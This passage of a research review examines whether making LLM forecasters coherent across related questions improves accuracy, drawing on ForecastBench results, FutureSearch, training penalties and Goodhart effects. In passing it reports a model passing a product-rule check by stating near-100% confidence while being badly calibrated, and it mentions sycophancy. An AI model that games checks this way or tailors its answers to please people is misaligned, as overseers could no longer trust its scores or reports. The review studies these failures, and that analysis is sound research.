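The questions came from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing benchmark. The training questions had resolved before March 2026. The test used 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, weighting the two groups equally. All were published between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the Qwen model's release. Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, with reductions in individual runs ranging from 8.7% to 9.8%. The total for a negation pair was typically off by 22 percentage points before training and 7 after, and the total for a partition by 47 points before and 15 after.

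Yuan and colleagues compared this system with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one of its parts. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Negation error | Partition error | Chain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −88.9% | −90.2% | −82.5% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52.4% | −66.6% | −37.4% |
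| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −72.1% | −57.4% | −49.8% |
| No reasoning, only probabilities | −2.7% | −85.0% | −86.8% | −79.4% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −21.8% | −19.1% | −2.2% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76.2% | −21.2% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Shrinking forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −15.2% | −1.3% | −23.7% |
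| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +61.4% | −4.9% | +5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make each cluster coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

In the last row, GPT-5.1 received a whole cluster of questions with its earlier forecasts and a list of the constraints, but not its earlier reasoning. Its instructions were to use its judgment about the events and not to adjust numbers only to make them consistent. It satisfied every constraint, but its Brier score rose to 0.158. Yuan and colleagues tested whether each method differed significantly from their own system, not from the original forecasts, so the 4% increase could be partly chance. When the same model received the reasoning and answered one question at a time, it left most of the violations in place but had a better score of 0.143, so someone choosing between these two sets of forecasts by coherence would have picked the less accurate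 one.

The comparisons also show which parts of the full system made it more accurate. Neither removing the penalty for violations (p = 0.70) nor replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question (p = 0.78) significantly changed the Brier score, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues are right that all three parts are necessary to improve both accuracy and coherence, but training on outcomes and reading GPT-5.1's reasons seem to have been enough to improve accuracy alone. Even a plain average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the full system (p = 0.21).

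The study is good evidence that a forecaster can become much more coherent without losing accuracy, but weak evidence that the added coherence made the forecasts more accurate. The system also needs someone to supply the logical relations, handles only three kinds of them, and would be expensive to run on large sets of questions.

### Coherence by arithmetic

GPT-5.1 could easily remove every violation because it was given the questions together. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 stock questions in one prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) makes the same point about models that state their confidence in several candidate answers at once, since they can then make the numbers agree with simple arithmetic.

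The paper proposes having the model generate alternatives to its own answer, asking for its confidence in each candidate separately, and then normalising the numbers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answer to a factual question, but also gives 60% and 30% to two incompatible alternatives. The total is 180%, so normalising reduces the 90% to 50%. Models tend to accept suggestions on unfamiliar topics, so a high total is a sign that the original confidence was too high. In the paper's tests, this approach gave better calibration than showing the candidates together. The excess over 100% is useful information that would be lost if the model made its numbers coherent before reporting them.

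### Repairs that use common sense

FutureSearch scored its agents' forecasts before and after its reviewing model revised them to be consistent with one another. The Brier score improved for all nine agents, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The smallest improvement was 0.0003, for the agent built on Claude Opus 5, and the largest was 0.0031, for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5. On the forecasts that the reviewing model changed, the average improvement was 0.0048.

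These gains are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place in FutureSearch's ranking. The agents that needed the most revision tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch concludes that an accurate but inconsistent agent can be improved right away.

That may be true, but the reviewer's knowledge could again explain the result, since agents with worse forecasts have more to gain from a knowledgeable reviewer. FutureSearch could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones, then comparing the gains. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the version without related questions kept nearly all of the improvement in accuracy.

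### Training on outcomes

Training can make a forecaster more coherent even when nobody rewards coherence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For a question such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, the model gave a name and the probability *q* that the name was right. Its reward was

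1 + 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the name was right, and −*q*² if it was wrong

If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected reward changes with *q* at a rate of 2(*c* − *q*), so the model does best by stating *q* = *c*. The extra 1 for a correct name encourages it to keep guessing on hard questions. Without this bonus, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

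After training, the model did better on Paleka and colleagues' checks for questions that resolve by 2028, although the training had not included those checks. The paper's main text reports that arbitrage scores improved by 44% and frequentist scores by 19%, but an appendix gives only 15% and 4%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The appendix also reports that arbitrage violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

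Training on outcomes should make forecasts somewhat more coherent, because it brings them closer to the truth, which lowers the maximum possible violation. Yuan and colleagues' version without a penalty also became more coherent, although it had the advantage of receiving related questions together.

Training for other purposes can improve calibration while making a model less coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human preferences. The further training reduced calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but increased violations of the product rule by 15%. The comparison used a single pair of older models answering factual questions, so it shows only that the two measures can move in different directions.

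### Training on the checks themselves

Outcomes are noisy and slow to arrive. On yes-or-no questions, a model that reasons badly may also guess the right answer about half the time and be rewarded for it. To address this, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, proposes additional rewards based on whether the model's reasoning is consistent and on its answers to related questions.

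Other researchers want to make consistency a general aim of training. In *Position* (2026), Itamar Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimise the relations between a model's answers instead of judging each answer alone. This would cover sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the person asking, and whether a model describes its own behaviour accurately. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit from the linear program as a penalty, and including reworded versions of each question so that inconsistencies between wordings also count. Andrews and Sarkar add that this profit can be calculated exactly for a whole set of answers, which may make it a less noisy reward than another trained model's judgement. They hope such training would lead a model to think through related events even when asked about only one.

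Matta and colleagues also suggest training against violations, and say that fine-tuning against errors in conjunctions and implications is unexplored. Yuan and colleagues have since explored part of this, using a penalty that includes chains of implications. Andrews reports that Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson had already shown in 2023 that training on a model's own output could improve coherence in models that learned from synthetic data.

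A penalty on violations doesn't identify which answer is wrong. For an event and its negation with stated probabilities *a* and *b*, the penalty (*a* + *b* − 1)² has the same slope, 2(*a* + *b* − 1), with respect to both answers. If the total exceeds 1, the penalty pushes both answers down equally, even if one was already right, so training on it is projection in small steps. Andrews accepts this limitation and proposes adding the penalty to other training signals, not using it alone.

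A model might also learn in training to pass some checks without being well calibrated. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model how confident it was in its answers to two-step questions. The confidence for the whole question should equal the confidence in the first step times the confidence in the second given the first. The model's stated confidence was almost always close to 100%, and since 1 × 1 = 1, it missed this target by only 0.06 on average, but its calibration error was 0.778. Measuring confidence by how often the model repeated an answer over 16 attempts gave a much lower calibration error, 0.251, even though it missed the target by more, 0.257.

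A partition check detects this solution. When the researchers added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had given to the same question, the total differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average. But a model can also easily avoid a partition penalty, for example by giving every outcome the same probability.

### What a pass is worth after training

A check is informative about accuracy if accurate forecasters pass it more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose half of all forecasters are accurate, and 80% of the accurate ones and 20% of the inaccurate ones pass a check. A pass then raises the probability that a forecaster is accurate from 50% to 80%. Now suppose developers train all the forecasters on the check, so that 98% of the accurate ones and 95% of the inaccurate ones pass. A pass then raises the probability only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.95), or 51%.

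Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues expect it to apply here, because ArbitrageForecaster showed that a forecaster can become more coherent without becoming more accurate. A failed check still proves that at least one answer is wrong, however the developers trained the model.

Yuan and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much the link between coherence and accuracy can weaken when forecasts are deliberately made coherent. If GPT-5.1's original forecasts count as an eleventh method, the rank correlation between negation error and Brier score is about 0.2, and the correlations for partition and chain errors are similar. In the stock-market test and FutureSearch's study, where nobody had deliberately repaired the forecasts for coherence, the correlations were 0.91 and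 0.85. The comparison is loose because all eleven methods start from the same forecasts and so differ less in the information they use. Leaving out the version of GPT-5.1 that worsened the score also raises the correlation for negations to 0.55. Still, six methods have lower negation error than the most accurate one.

FutureSearch's consistency score has the same weakness. If an agent's forecasts have already been repaired, the same reviewer should find little to change. The agent will then score well even if the repair barely changed its accuracy, as with Claude Opus 5. The score can help in choosing an agent before the repair, but not in comparing agents after it.

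### Checks that training has not seen

One remedy is to train on some laws of probability and test on others. This would have revealed that ArbitrageForecaster's improvement was narrow. However, the laws overlap, so a check may not be as new as it looks. Suppose a model satisfies negation and every partition. Then A, "B but not A" and "neither" must add up to 100%, and so must "A or B" and "neither". Subtracting one equation from the other gives the "but" check:

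P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)

The sum rule similarly follows from negation and partitions, so withholding either check from training would add nothing if the training had fully succeeded. The product rule is a better check to withhold because it involves a conditional forecast, which the partitions do not determine. Testing on subjects left out of training would also help, since a model may learn to be coherent about elections but not about medicine.

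Paleka and colleagues also suggest drawing several checks at random for each question, mainly so that training on many of them takes less computation. This also keeps a model from being tuned to one particular relation. But random checks can miss rare failures. If a model fails one check in a thousand, 100 random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding a failure. Random checks also find only the kinds of violation on the list. The forecaster that gave each of three bills a 50% chance, and any two of them no chance of both passing, would pass any number of checks on pairs of bills.

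Both Andrews and Paleka et al. propose using a second model, an adversary, to search for the rare failures by writing checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. This should work much better than random sampling, but the easiest way to make a coherent forecaster fail is to write a faulty question, such as a "negation" with a slightly different deadline. Someone would have to check the adversary's questions carefully, or the training would punish correct answers. The adversary may also miss the same relations as the forecaster, especially if both come from the same company.

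Even a perfect adversary could only force the forecaster to become fully coherent, which could leave in place a false premise that runs through all its answers. Paleka and colleagues mention repeatedly training a model on its own repaired forecasts, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero won, lost or drew each game, but a forecaster that learned only from its own repaired answers would have nothing comparable to correct a false premise.

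### A predictor trained to be consistent

The same problem would arise with the Predictor in LawZero's Scientist AI. Its training is meant to close the gap between its direct answers and its averages over explanations. Once training has closed that gap on certain kinds of question, a small gap on similar questions is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

The textile plant shows why. Its 30.7% chance of closing was an average of 11.4% if the Gazette is careful (a 25.8% chance) and 37.4% if it isn't. Suppose a Predictor gets the last three numbers right but gives a direct answer of 45%. Training can remove the inconsistency by lowering the direct answer to 30.7%. It can also do so by raising the 37.4% to 56.7%:

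0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.567 = 0.45

The Predictor would then be coherent but wrong about the plant in both answers. Either solution satisfies a penalty on the gap alone. Scientist AI's full training objective also depends on the data, so it would rule out the second solution, but a tester who sees only the answers can't tell how well the training enforced the data-dependent part of the objective.

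Developers could withhold some measurements from the dataset and check the Predictor's forecasts against them. For things that someone can measure, this would test whether the Predictor had learned from the data or had only made its answers consistent with each other. But there is no measurement of a politician's private intentions to withhold. A tester could ask about kinds of hidden cause that the training had left out, but this would again check only whether the answers were consistent with each other.

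Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors, but this might not hold for such a Predictor. If training shrinks the gaps faster than the errors, a gap that once indicated a small error could accompany a large one. Researchers would have to measure the relation again on the trained system, using questions with known answers.
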